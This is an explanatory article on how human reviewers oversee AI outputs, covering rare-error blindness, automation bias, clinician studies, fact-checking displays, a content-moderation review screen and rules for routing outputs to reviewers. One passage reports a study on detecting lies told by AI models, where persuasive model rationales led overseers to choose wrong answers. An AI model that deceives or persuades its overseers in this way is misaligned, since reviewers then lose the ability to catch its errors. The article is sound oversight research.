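People reject less often when the thing they are looking for becomes rare, although they don't calculate a best cut-off. Most of the evidence comes from visual search, where a person says whether a target is present, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate rose four-fold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%.

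Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared people's performance when targets were rare, usually in 2% to 5% of cases, and when they appeared in about half. When targets were rare, people had a much higher criterion, meaning they needed more evidence before reporting one (Hedges' g = 1.80), but their sensitivity, or ability to tell targets from other things, hardly differed (g = 0.13, not significant). Radiologists and airport security officers showed no clear difference from novices. The average shift in criterion may be overestimated, because smaller studies tended to report bigger shifts and more than half of the eligible results lacked usable data.

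This explains why remedies for the effect tend to work poorly. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find rare targets, and it also increased false alarms, as lowering the cut-off would.

Majority voting can also increase the share of errors missed. In one study in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), when 10% of cases contained the target, the average person missed more than half of the targets, and combining more people's judgements raised the miss rate. For example, if three people each miss 60% of errors independently, a majority vote misses about 65%.

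#### Feedback

Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in studies that gave people feedback after every case on whether they had been right. When targets are rare, most of that feedback confirms that no target was present, so people learn to expect none. An organisation that scores its reviewers case by case may therefore be teaching them to accept outputs.

Withholding feedback can also be risky, because reviewers may become stricter as errors become rarer. In earlier experiments, people who sorted items into categories with no sharp boundary and got no feedback widened a category as its members became rarer. A moderator who does the same may respond to an improving classifier by rejecting labels they would once have accepted. Caruso and colleagues note that visual search experiments don't reliably show this widening, so it is more of a worry where reviewers judge matters of degree than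 where they look for a definite mistake.

#### Mind wandering

A competing explanation is that people stop paying attention. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), 60 people looked for a letter T among Ls in 1,420 displays. The T was present in 10% of displays for some participants and 50% for others. After a quarter of the displays, participants reported whether they had been thinking about the task.

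People whose minds had wandered missed more targets and also reported more targets that weren't there. This fits a drop in sensitivity, because a higher criterion would have reduced the false alarms. In most of the statistical comparisons, the rarity of the targets explained little about the misses beyond what mind wandering already explained. Dewis and colleagues still conclude that rarity probably has some direct effect, partly because much earlier work supports one.

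The two accounts lead to different remedies. A reviewer with a high criterion may need to know the consequences of missing an error, while one whose mind wanders may need shorter sessions or more varied work. The evidence for mind wandering is weaker because it rests on people's reports of their own thoughts during a dull task. In *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, an experiment with only 16 people supervising an automated system, mind wandering didn't depend on how reliable the system was.

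### Automation bias and complacency

People in the search experiments had no machine to help them, but a reviewer sees a machine's answer and may follow it instead of looking for evidence, which is called automation bias. Complacency is the related habit of checking an automated system less often than one should. In an influential review of both, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) argued that they overlap and that attention is central to each.

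*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an experiment that varied the automation's reliability. People detected more of the automation's failures when it failed more often, but even when it was unreliable, they detected fewer failures than people who did the task by hand.

Relying on an accurate machine is often sensible. A record of being right 98% of the time is strong evidence that the next output is right too, and the formula for the best cut-off already accounts for this. But when reviewers gather less evidence because a machine has given an answer, their sensitivity falls, and no choice of cut-off can make up for that.

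Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes an eye-tracking experiment in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers the AI missed, the median reader found 71% without the prompts but only 39% with them. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, readers looked at those cancers less often and for less time with the prompts. The test was small and contained far more AI errors than normal practice would.

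Wrong advice may mislead reviewers whether it comes from a machine or a person. Sánchez also describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice from either an AI or a supposed human expert, and it harmed their accuracy to a similar extent. In another trial, 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, but those who received wrong suggestions from a language model still reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered ones. The training didn't solve the problem, and without an untrained group, the trial can't show whether it helped.

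### Aversion after a visible mistake

Reviewers can also reject outputs they should accept. Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to use a machine's answers, often after seeing the machine make a mistake. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* attributes it partly to people expecting automation to be perfect, which leads them to give a single error too much weight and underestimate the machine's reliability.

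*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites an experiment by Papenmeier and colleagues in which people thought a model less accurate when it failed on tasks described as "easy" than on tasks described as "difficult" or "impossible". This is reasonable if tasks that are easy for people are also easy for the model. Otherwise, a mistake on an easy task may be poor evidence about the rest of the model's work.

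A new mistake should change the reviewer's estimate of the machine's error rate, but usually only slightly. If 4 of the last 200 outputs were wrong and then another wrong one turns up, the estimated error rate rises from 2% to about 2.5%, and the best catch rate rises from 20% to about 23%. If the reviewer instead acts as though the machine were wrong 10% of the time, the result is a loss of 0.72 points instead of a gain of 0.17, as shown in the earlier table.

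Trusting such a machine too much does less harm. A reviewer who believed that the error rate was 0.2% when it was really 2% would catch only about 2% of the errors and gain 0.03 points, so review would lose almost all of its benefit but would not make the results worse. If some of the missed errors are disastrous, though, trusting the machine too much can easily be the more harmful mistake.

Reviewers may reject good outputs because they have seen the machine make a mistake. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* also points to reviewers' overconfidence in their own abilities, which can occur without any bad experience with the machine.

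### How often clinicians follow wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is a well-known demonstration of automation bias in medicine. In the study, 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

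The effect is large, but the study probably exaggerates it. The AI was simulated. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, and then 12 of the next 40 were wrong, a far higher error rate than Sánchez would expect from a system in clinical use. The radiologists also never read the images without the AI, so the higher figure in each pair includes help from a correct suggestion. The drop therefore overstates how much worse they did with wrong suggestions than they would have done alone.

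*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compared readings with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called 63.3% unremarkable without AI and 23.3% with it. Very experienced readers called 63.3% unremarkable in both conditions. Each group made only 30 such readings per condition, so the contrast with the very experienced radiologists in the mammography study may not mean much.

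#### Primary care physicians

In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI listened and suggested diagnoses, which the physicians saw in only some of the consultations. When the AI was wrong, the physicians' first diagnosis matched its suggestion in 56.9% of consultations where they saw it and 40.4% where they didn't.

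All of the first figure would look like over-reliance without the second for comparison. The AI appears responsible for about 17 percentage points of it, and even that is uncertain because the difference was not statistically significant (P = .09). At least one author is affiliated with the AI's maker.

If the AI was right in all the other consultations, physicians agreed with it in about 82% of them when they saw its suggestion and 64% when they didn't, a difference of 18 points. So right and wrong suggestions influenced physicians by roughly the same amount. The AI still helped overall because it was right more often than not.

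#### Nurses

The closest of these experiments to accept-or-reject review is *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026). In it, 59 nurses and 9 physicians each accepted or rejected 21 recommendations, 11 of which were wrong. They accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations, exactly half, and rejected 112 of 680 correct ones, or 16.5%. (The second figure includes some unanswered cases that the researchers counted as rejections. Without those it is 13.2%.)

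These rates give a d' of about 0.98 and a c of about 0.49. More than half the recommendations were wrong, and each kind of right decision earned equal points, so the best c would have been slightly below zero. The rarity of errors therefore can't explain why participants accepted so readily. But their low sensitivity was the bigger problem. They made the right decision 66% of the time, and the best cut-off would have raised that only to about 69%.

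Participants trusted the wrong recommendations less, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, but still accepted half of them. Signal detection theory helps explain this, because a reviewer can be somewhat suspicious of an output without being suspicious enough to reject it. Survey evidence that reviewers are suitably sceptical therefore doesn't show that they reject errors.

#### Dermatologists

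Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, seem to have found the opposite. They asked 223 dermatologists to judge whether 24 skin lesions were benign or malignant, first alone and then with an AI's answer beside their own. The AI was right in 19 of the 24 cases, and participants knew its overall accuracy. The dermatologists switched to the right answer in only 139 of the 1,384 cases (10%) where they had been wrong and the AI was right, and switched to the wrong answer in 82 of the 569 cases (14%) where they had been right and the AI was wrong. Their accuracy rose by about one point, to 65%, whereas copying the AI would have given them 79%.

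#### Why the results differ

Much of the contrast between the nurses and the dermatologists comes from what the researchers counted. The 14% is over-reliance in the narrow sense described earlier, while the 50% also includes errors the nurses would have made alone. The table puts the studies on a more equal footing by showing how often people ended up with a wrong answer when the AI was wrong:

| Participants | Without seeing the AI's answer | After seeing the AI's wrong answer |
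|---|---|---|
| Primary care physicians (Cusacovich and colleagues) | 40% | 57% |
| Dermatologists (Küper and colleagues) | 49% | 56% |
| Mostly nurses (Choudhury and colleagues) | not measured | 50% |
| Inexperienced radiologists (Dratsch and colleagues) | not measured | 80% |
| Very experienced radiologists (Dratsch and colleagues) | not measured | 55% |

The measures still aren't identical. For example, the table counts only diagnoses that matched the AI's for the physicians, and it also counts answers near the middle of the scale for the dermatologists. But the groups now look similar, apart from the inexperienced radiologists. The dermatologists let through about as many of the AI's errors as the nurses did, mostly because they had made the same errors before they saw its answer.

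The dermatologists stand out for how little they used good advice. They committed to an answer first, which may have made them reluctant to change it, and keeping it took no effort. But this can't be the whole explanation. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists’ Accuracy*, twelve dermatologists also classified images alone before they had an AI's help. Yet when they were right and the AI was wrong, they switched to its answer 39% of the time, and their overall accuracy rose from 65.0% to 73.6%.

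Aversion to the AI after seeing it make a mistake is also an unlikely explanation, since the 223 dermatologists learned which of its answers were wrong only at the end. Self-confidence is a more likely explanation. The dermatologists had 15 years of experience on average, and those with more experience relied on the AI slightly less. They may have thought that an AI with 80% accuracy could not help them much, although their own accuracy was 63%.

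Sánchez suggests that people use advice well when they can check it with little effort, such as when an AI marks a spot on a scan and the reader looks there. Checking a complete diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. None of these experiments tested that idea, but it would explain why the primary care physicians followed right and wrong suggestions about equally.

In all four experiments in the table, the AI was wrong in at least a fifth of the test cases. Many organisations will review outputs from machines that are wrong far less often. The results on rare targets and on reliable automation suggest that their reviewers will catch a smaller share of the errors than the clinicians in these experiments did.

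## What the reviewer needs to see

The information on a review screen can change a reviewer's sensitivity, their criterion or both. A quotation that contradicts a summary helps the reviewer tell that the summary is wrong. A fluent argument in favour of the summary may only make them more willing to accept it, whether or not it is right. A screen can show the raw input, facts the machine lacked, the machine's evidence, its reasoning, its verdict, its confidence and its record on similar cases. Each exposes some errors and can mislead in its own way.

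### The raw input and the facts the machine lacked

The raw input lets a reviewer find misreadings and omissions. A reviewer who sees only an extract, or only the machine's summary, can't tell what is missing. For example, a moderator who saw the title of the wampum belt post without its caption could not have spotted the error. But a full input takes time to read, and it can falsely reassure the reviewer, since an output can match the input perfectly and still be wrong because of something outside it.

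To catch that kind of error, the reviewer needs facts the machine didn't have, such as the news from Kamloops. But a reviewer free to use outside knowledge can also bring in prejudice. Punzi and colleagues cite research in which people overseeing decisions about vulnerable groups confirmed stereotypes they already held.

#### Child-welfare screening in Allegheny County

The best field evidence on separate information comes from a software fault. In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave its child-welfare hotline staff a tool that scores the risk to the children in each case from 1 to 20. The staff decide whether to send a case for investigation. If a child's predicted risk of removal from home scores 18 or more, the tool flags the case, and staff need a supervisor's approval to close it without an investigation.

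The county later discovered that database queries had been wrongly returning zeros for some of the tool's inputs. Most scores were still about right, but some were too low or too high. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores for 11,802 cases and compared them with what the workers had seen and done.

Workers often made up for scores that were too low. When the displayed score was 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% of the cases with a higher true score for investigation, and around 30% of the rest. They seem to have chosen well, since more than half of the investigated families in the first group later received services, compared with 15% of those in the second.

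Workers did less well with scores that were too high. They sent 57% of wrongly flagged cases for investigation, compared with 66% of all flagged cases, so the fault made only a modest difference to their decisions.

A follow-up by the same researchers, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022), also titled *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, adds two cautions. The fault did not occur at random, so the cases with lowered scores may have been riskier than even their true scores indicated. Only 41 cases in the follow-up had a wrong flag, too few for a firm conclusion, though there is weak evidence that the flag led workers to investigate families unnecessarily.

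Throughout, the workers could still consult the call itself and the county's original records, where the missing information was correct. Many had also learned to screen cases before the tool existed. They could reach a good decision from the other material even if they didn't notice that a score was wrong. Separate information can therefore protect against faults that nobody knows about.

The tool gave no explanation for its scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that a list of the inputs might have exposed the false zeros. But workers might also have trusted the list, stopped opening the original records, and so missed more of the high-risk children.

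### Testing the machine's evidence, reasoning and verdict separately

An AI system that checks facts can show its user a verdict, the reasoning behind it or just the sources it found. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study that was later revised, tested these separately. Participants judged the accuracy of single sentences written by Gemini, Google's AI model. The full set had 1,918 sentences from answers to real users, and trained fact-checkers had already established which were accurate.

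The AI checker split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out relevant quotations, reasoned about each claim, and then gave a verdict on each claim and on the whole sentence. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and took the majority verdict. Its confidence was the share of usable runs that agreed with that verdict.

The researchers divided crowdworkers into ten groups, with about 72 people in each. One group had no help from the AI. The others saw different parts of the checker's work:

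- search results only
- search results with selected quotations, which the paper calls evidence
- six combinations of evidence with reasoning, verdicts and confidence
- a "debate", with one argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it was not

Everyone could do research online, and those with help from the AI saw several warnings that it might mislead them. The main results cover the 280 sentences where the checker was least confident. Its verdicts were right on 60.5% of these, compared with 87.7% of the full set.

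People without help were right 67.3% of the time. (One caption in the paper gives 69.3%, but the lower figure fits the paper's other results.) Search results with evidence raised accuracy to 73.3%, the only statistically significant improvement. Accuracy was 68.7% with search results alone and 64.9% with the debate.

The average conceals larger effects in opposite directions. The table separates sentences on which the AI's verdict was right from those on which it was wrong. A sentence is either accurate or inaccurate, so someone who is right when the AI is wrong has in effect rejected its verdict, even if they never saw it. This makes it possible to calculate an approximate d' and c for each group:

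| What people saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Sensitivity (d') | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 1.18 | 0.23 |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 0.95 | 0.60 |

(The 45% follows from that group's overall accuracy of 69.8%.)

Showing people evidence mainly raised their sensitivity. It helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong, perhaps because an AI can find good sources even when it draws the wrong conclusion from them. Showing the AI's reasoning and verdicts mainly shifted the criterion toward acceptance, so people accepted more of its conclusions, including the wrong ones, and the gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

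As a rough estimate, if these rates held for other sentences, evidence alone would work better than the fuller display whenever the AI was right less than about 74% of the time. Above about 76%, the AI would do better with no reviewer, so the fuller display would be the best choice only in the narrow range between. In practice the rates would change on easier sentences, and Jain and colleagues found that some other displays did better than evidence where the AI was more confident. The best display therefore depends on which outputs reach the reviewer.

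The advantage of evidence is less certain than the harm from verdicts. With nine displays compared against one baseline, a single result at p = .023 could easily be luck. Evidence was significantly better than only two other displays, the debate and the verdict with confidence. In another test with a bonus for accuracy, people with evidence scored 72.4% and those without help 68.9%, not a significant difference. The drop in accuracy when people saw wrong verdicts with reasoning was much larger and less likely to be chance (p < .001).

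#### The effect of practice

Jain and colleagues later returned to the same pool of participants, who by then had more experience of checking facts. On the 280 sentences, people without help now scored 74.1%. Showing evidence no longer raised accuracy significantly, and the full display with reasoning, verdicts and confidence lowered it to 70.0%.

Experienced reviewers can probably find good sources themselves, so they gain less from a machine that does this for them. They also have more to lose by following it. A display that helped new reviewers in a pilot may be useless or harmful a few months later, so an organisation needs to test it again as its reviewers gain experience.

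#### Offering several answers

Another idea is to show several possible answers, so that the reviewer has to choose between them. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tried this on 3,957 questions on topics such as facts, deception and unsafe plans. Anthropic's model Sonnet supplied up to three candidate answers, each with a short rationale. Participants saw the answers in random order without confidence figures, which the researchers hoped would stop them from simply deferring to the model's top answer.

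Groups of three people voting without help were right on 36.7% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong when it answered alone, but on only 20.6% when they had the candidate answers. On questions Sonnet got right, the candidate answers raised the groups' accuracy by 7.3 points. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%, so an organisation that measured only the average would not have noticed that its reviewers were correcting far fewer of the model's errors. A second method, in which Gemini split each question into smaller tasks and filled in most of the answers, had a similar effect.

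In a test on detecting lies by AI models, having the right answer on the screen didn't help participants much. When Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another candidate was right, participants who picked one of the candidates chose the right one only 11% of the time. The comparison wasn't a controlled experiment, so differences between the groups may explain part of these results. But the results suggest that persuasive rationales can mislead people even when nothing on the screen marks one answer as the machine's choice.

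### The dispute over explanations

Researchers in explainable AI have developed many ways to show how a machine reached its answer. An explanation may list the features that counted most, state a rule, point to influential training examples or describe what change to the input would have changed the answer. Many designers expect explanations to help reviewers find errors, and in principle they can, because a reviewer may notice a false premise or a step that doesn't follow. But an explanation can also sound convincing when the answer is wrong.

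#### When people bother to check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefits. On this view, people accept wrong answers partly because checking isn't worth the effort, and an explanation helps if it makes checking easy enough.

Suppose a reviewer expects 10% of outputs to be wrong and thinks catching an error is worth ten minutes of effort. Even if checking catches every error, it is worth at most one minute per output. If the reviewer expects only 2% to be wrong, the limit falls to 12 seconds. An explanation that takes a minute to read is then not worth reading, however informative it is.

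Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea in five studies with 731 people, who had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. When the AI's route is highlighted, a person can check it by following it, which is much quicker than solving a large maze. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation was easy to use. Higher rewards for correct answers also reduced over-reliance.

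Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps a person verify the answer, and that even an accurate account of the machine's reasoning doesn't improve them otherwise. They doubt that such verification is often possible. A reviewer can check a solution to a maze by tracing the route, but no explanation lets them verify whether a borrower will repay a loan next year.

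The two positions agree about mazes but differ on how much designers can gain from better explanations and stronger incentives. The DeepMind study gives some support to each. The display that helped showed quotations, which people could compare directly with the sentence. But a bonus for accuracy did not reduce over-reliance on reasoning and verdicts. The bonus did raise the accuracy of people without help from 61.4% to 67.1% on the sentences the AI got wrong, so it seems to have increased their effort. Extra effort apparently wasn't enough to overcome a misleading argument.

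#### What the pooled results show

In a 2024 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations had no significant effect on how well people and AI performed together. That result is an average over very different kinds of explanation, such as a highlighted route and a list of statistical weights, so some may help and others may do harm.

Their 2026 update on generative AI found that explanations were associated with augmentation. This is weaker support for explanations than it may seem, because an explanation that merely persuades people to copy a good machine also increases augmentation. If the AI in the DeepMind study had been right 95% of the time, reasoning and verdicts would have looked very helpful, even though the reviewers would have done worse than the AI alone. Experiments that include explanations may also differ from the others in their tasks and participants.

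#### Explanations in a real selection process

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in which 228 people screened 48 proposals. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendations, and some also saw a written rationale for each recommendation. Over 3,002 decisions, both groups with AI made better choices than the people who worked alone. The rationales made people follow the AI more but did not improve their choices further.

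iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, a later account of the experiment, reports that evaluators given rationales were less likely to challenge the AI when it was wrong. The rationales therefore seem to have suppressed the overrides that make a reviewer useful. Lane and colleagues also found tentative evidence that rationales led people to reject promising but unconventional ideas.

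How closely people read the rationales may matter. An earlier version of the paper, *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), linked closer engagement with the rationales to more overrides on objective criteria. This fits the argument about checking, since a reviewer can look up whether a proposal meets an objective criterion but has little evidence for checking a judgement of its quality. But people already inclined to disagree may have read more closely, so the link doesn't prove that careful reading caused the overrides.

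Even a truthful explanation can distort a decision by changing what the reviewer attends to. Wan, Belo and colleagues (2024), in *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It*, studied counsellors at a public employment service who used a prediction model. They argue that when an explanation includes a feature that conflicts with the counsellor's beliefs, the counsellor gives that feature too much attention and neglects others that matter.

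#### Finding unfair reasons

The case for showing reasons is stronger when the reason itself may be the error. A reviewer who sees only "decline the loan" can't tell whether the machine penalised the applicant for being a woman. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants decided on real $10,000 loans with help from an AI's predictions. When explanations showed that the AI had penalised non-White or female borrowers, participants were more likely to override the recommendation that would make the most money.

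When their own bonuses depended on repayment, study participants wanted the predictions but avoided the explanations. An organisation that wants reviewers to look for unfair reasons should therefore put those reasons on the main screen, because reviewers may have a motive not to click on them. It also needs to show the features the machine actually used, because a plausible rationale written afterwards could omit an unfair reason.

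### The verdict and the machine's confidence

A reviewer who accepts or rejects an output usually has to see it. Seeing it lets the reviewer catch obviously absurd errors and know which claim to test. But it also influences people who have no good reason to follow the output. Punzi and colleagues describe a pilot study in which legal experts took account of a machine's recommendations even when these were based on irrelevant or random factors.

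Some designs can hide the machine's verdict from the reviewer. With two possible labels, the reviewer can choose one and the software can compare it with the machine's. This doesn't work if the queue contains only items that a classifier flagged as hate speech, because the reviewer then already knows the verdict.

Confidence scores can direct a reviewer to uncertain cases, such as ambiguous or badly worded inputs, but not to errors that the machine makes consistently. If a classifier has learned that a certain phrase is always hateful, it will label every post that quotes the phrase as hateful with high confidence, including posts that condemn it.

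The confidence score must also help the reviewer tell right answers from wrong ones. Shi and colleagues asked models to state their confidence in their answers. When a right answer was compared with a wrong one, the right answer had the higher confidence about 73% of the time for Sonnet and 68% for Gemini, where guessing would give 50%. Scores like these are useful for ranking a large batch of outputs, but they are a weak reason to accept any particular one.

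Calibrated confidence can also mislead reviewers. The DeepMind checker's confidence matched its accuracy fairly well, and was never above 62% on the 280 hardest sentences. When the AI was wrong, participants who saw its verdict with this low figure still did significantly worse than people without help. Showing the verdict alone had no significant effect, although the study was too small to show that the confidence figure caused the difference. A designer can avoid the problem by using confidence to choose which outputs to send for review, but not showing it to the reviewer.

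### The machine's record on similar cases

A reviewer can learn from a record of past errors how often the machine goes wrong on similar outputs, which the case alone can't show. Cabrera and colleagues' bird experiment showed how much this can help people who also know the subject. The record helps the reviewer choose the right criterion for a group of outputs but, unlike evidence, doesn't help them tell a wrong output from a correct one within that group.

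Suppose a classifier is wrong on 2% of posts overall but on 30% of those that quote a slur in order to condemn it (invented numbers). Suppose also that the reviewer has a d' of 1.90, as in the earlier examples, and that rejecting a label flips it. If the reviewer uses the best cut-off for a 2% error rate, they catch about 14% of the errors in this group. If they know that the group's error rate is 30% and use the best cut-off for that, they catch about 69% but also reject 8% of the correct labels. Accuracy in the group then rises by 15 percentage points instead of 4.

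Reviewers seem to want information about both the AI and their own task. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student test answers. Many tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier with approaches such as using what they knew of the AI's strengths and weaknesses to look for points it had awarded unjustly. They asked for more insight into the AI's capabilities and a clear statement of their own task.

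A record's error rates are unreliable for small groups. Three errors in ten cases is consistent with a true error rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the screen should show the number of cases as well as the percentage. Rates also go out of date when users change how they write or developers update the machine, so the record needs a start date and should begin again after each update. A sudden rise in a group's error rate, or in the number of posts that fit no known group, can be a sign of such a change before overall accuracy shifts.

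A record that counts an output as correct whenever a reviewer accepted it will miss errors that the machine and the reviewers share. This is the most serious fault, and it is harder to see. Two moderators upheld the removal of the wampum belt post, so a record built from their decisions would have counted that removal as correct. The record should come from cases that someone has checked with more time and information than an ordinary review allows.

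### A review screen for content moderation

The following specification applies these findings to the wampum belt post. It assumes that a classifier flags a post for removal and a moderator decides whether to remove it.

| Part of the screen | Content for this post | Errors it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| The post as users saw it | Picture, title and full caption, with any text it replies to | The classifier misread or ignored part of the post |
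| The rule and its exceptions | The ban on hate speech, and the exception for quoting hateful language to condemn it | The classifier applied the rule without the exception |
| Outside facts | Dated news reports about the graves at Kamloops, quoted word for word with links | The post refers to something the classifier didn't know |
| What the classifier used | The words that triggered the flag, and whether it processed the caption and the picture | It relied on a fragment or had missing inputs |
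| Record on similar posts | Share of wrong flags among posts that quote slurs to condemn them, with the number of posts and the dates | The post belongs to a group where the classifier is weak |
| Proposed decision | "Remove as hate speech", on one line | The decision plainly doesn't fit the post |

The post comes first and takes up most of the screen, since the other parts are only useful to someone who has read it. The outside facts come from an automatic search, which should cover both sides. A search only for reasons to remove the post would probably have returned pages about the phrase's history as a slogan for destroying Indigenous culture, which would have been accurate but misleading about this artist's intent. The moderator should be able to see the search terms and run a new search, because a list of sources doesn't show what the search left out.

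The moderator needs the same screen for posts that the classifier proposes to leave up. The monkey emojis in the 2025 posts would look harmless to a moderator who didn't know they were used as a racist code, so for posts like these the outside facts should include recent examples of coded language. The record should show how often the classifier has missed such language.

The screen leaves out a written argument for removal and a confidence percentage. Both tend to make people accept more decisions, whether right or wrong, and neither gives the moderator anything to check. If a rule forbids decisions based on certain characteristics, such as the user's ethnicity, the screen should show whether the classifier used them.

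The "accept" and "reject" buttons should also name their consequences, such as "remove the post" and "leave the post up", because a moderator who sees only "reject" may think it means rejecting the post. A third button should send the post and the sources, but not the first moderator's opinion, to someone with relevant knowledge, for instance of Indigenous art and history.

All this takes longer to read than a label. In the DeepMind study, people spent longer on each sentence with every form of assistance, and longest with search results alone. A moderator with only a few seconds per post will read the proposed decision and little else, so an organisation that can't allow more time should show fewer items or review fewer posts.

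Nobody can say whether this screen would have prevented the wrongful removal of the wampum belt post, because Meta never found out why its two reviewers got it wrong. Before adopting the design, an organisation should test it on posts with known answers, giving some moderators the full screen and others only the post and the rule. It should compare catch rates and false rejection rates separately, since a display that lowers both may leave overall accuracy unchanged.

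## Choosing which outputs go to a reviewer

A reviewer who needs three minutes per output and reviews for six hours a day gets through 120 outputs. If the machine produces 2,000 a day, 94% take effect without review. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, argues that human oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers, as well as on appointing competent people.

Many systems send reviewers the outputs the machine is least confident about. This is often sensible, but it does not account for how likely the reviewer is to help or how long the review takes.

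### The routing rule

The earlier formula for the value of review also works for a single output, if p is the chance that this particular output is wrong. Review is worthwhile when the expected gain exceeds k, the cost of the reviewer's time:

```
p·h·r·G − (1 − p)·f·s·L > k
```

As before, G is the saving from correcting an error and L is the cost of introducing one. Solving for p gives the threshold above which an output should go to a reviewer:

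```
p > (k + f·s·L) / (h·r·G + f·s·L)
```

The reviewer from the earlier examples has h = 0.60, f = 0.05, r = 0.8 and s = 0.5. If an error takes up an hour of someone's time, whoever makes it, and a review takes three minutes, the threshold is 4.5/30.3, or about 15%. It was 5% before counting the review time.

If more outputs pass the threshold than reviewers have time for, the organisation should prioritise them by expected gain per minute of review. This order can differ a lot from a ranking by risk. In this invented example, output A is a summary that may overstate its source, and output B is a figure that the reviewer can check against a table. The other rates are as above.

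| | Output A | Output B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it is wrong | 40% | 20% |
| Repair rate | 20% | 90% |
| Time to review | 10 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Net errors removed per 100 reviews | 3.3 | 8.8 |
| Net errors removed per hour | 0.2 | 1.8 |

Output A is twice as likely to be wrong, but an hour spent on outputs like B removes about nine times as many errors.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, tested a similar rule on 720 answers to questions about financial reports and scientific claims. They had put errors in half of the answers. They ranked the answers in one queue by risk alone, and in the other by risk multiplied by how easily the evidence allowed a correction and by how much the error mattered. There was time to review 144 answers from each queue, and almost all of these were wrong. But the evidence supplied a definite correction for only about 43 of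 the errors in the first queue, compared with about 102 in the second.

This test had no human reviewers, and the researchers themselves set the scores for how correctable each type of error was. The second queue also left more serious harm in place, because the worst errors tended to be the hardest to correct. It never reached any of the 60 answers that overstated the scope of a finding. Park and colleagues gave no credit for withholding a wrong answer without correcting it. Where a reviewer can stop a dangerous output, an organisation should also count the value of stopping it in r·G.

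The routing rule is closely related to one that C. K. Chow published in 1970 for pattern-recognition machines. Under Chow's reject option, a machine withholds its answer when the chance of an error exceeds the cost of withholding divided by the cost of an error. If the reviewer is faultless (h = r = 1 and f = 0), the routing rule becomes p > k/G, which is Chow's rule. In the example this lowers the threshold from 15% to 5%, so an organisation that plans for faultless reviewers will send its reviewers many outputs that aren't worth their time. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026), which relates thresholds to review budgets, explicitly assumes that reviewers are faultless. Systems that learn to defer avoid this assumption. Their developers train them on a particular person's answers as well as the right ones, so that they pass on the cases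 where that person is likely to do better. However, Jain and colleagues point out that the standard versions treat human skill as fixed, whereas the people in their study improved with practice.

### Where routing by confidence worked

In the DeepMind fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, the AI alone was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences. People working without help, with a majority vote on each sentence, were right on 80.6%, so giving them every sentence would have lowered accuracy by about seven points. The researchers instead gave people only the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, and kept the AI's verdict on the rest.

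| | AI alone | People without help | People shown evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the 280 sentences | 60.5% | 71.3% | 84.5% |
| Right answers among the 280 | 169 | 200 | 237 |
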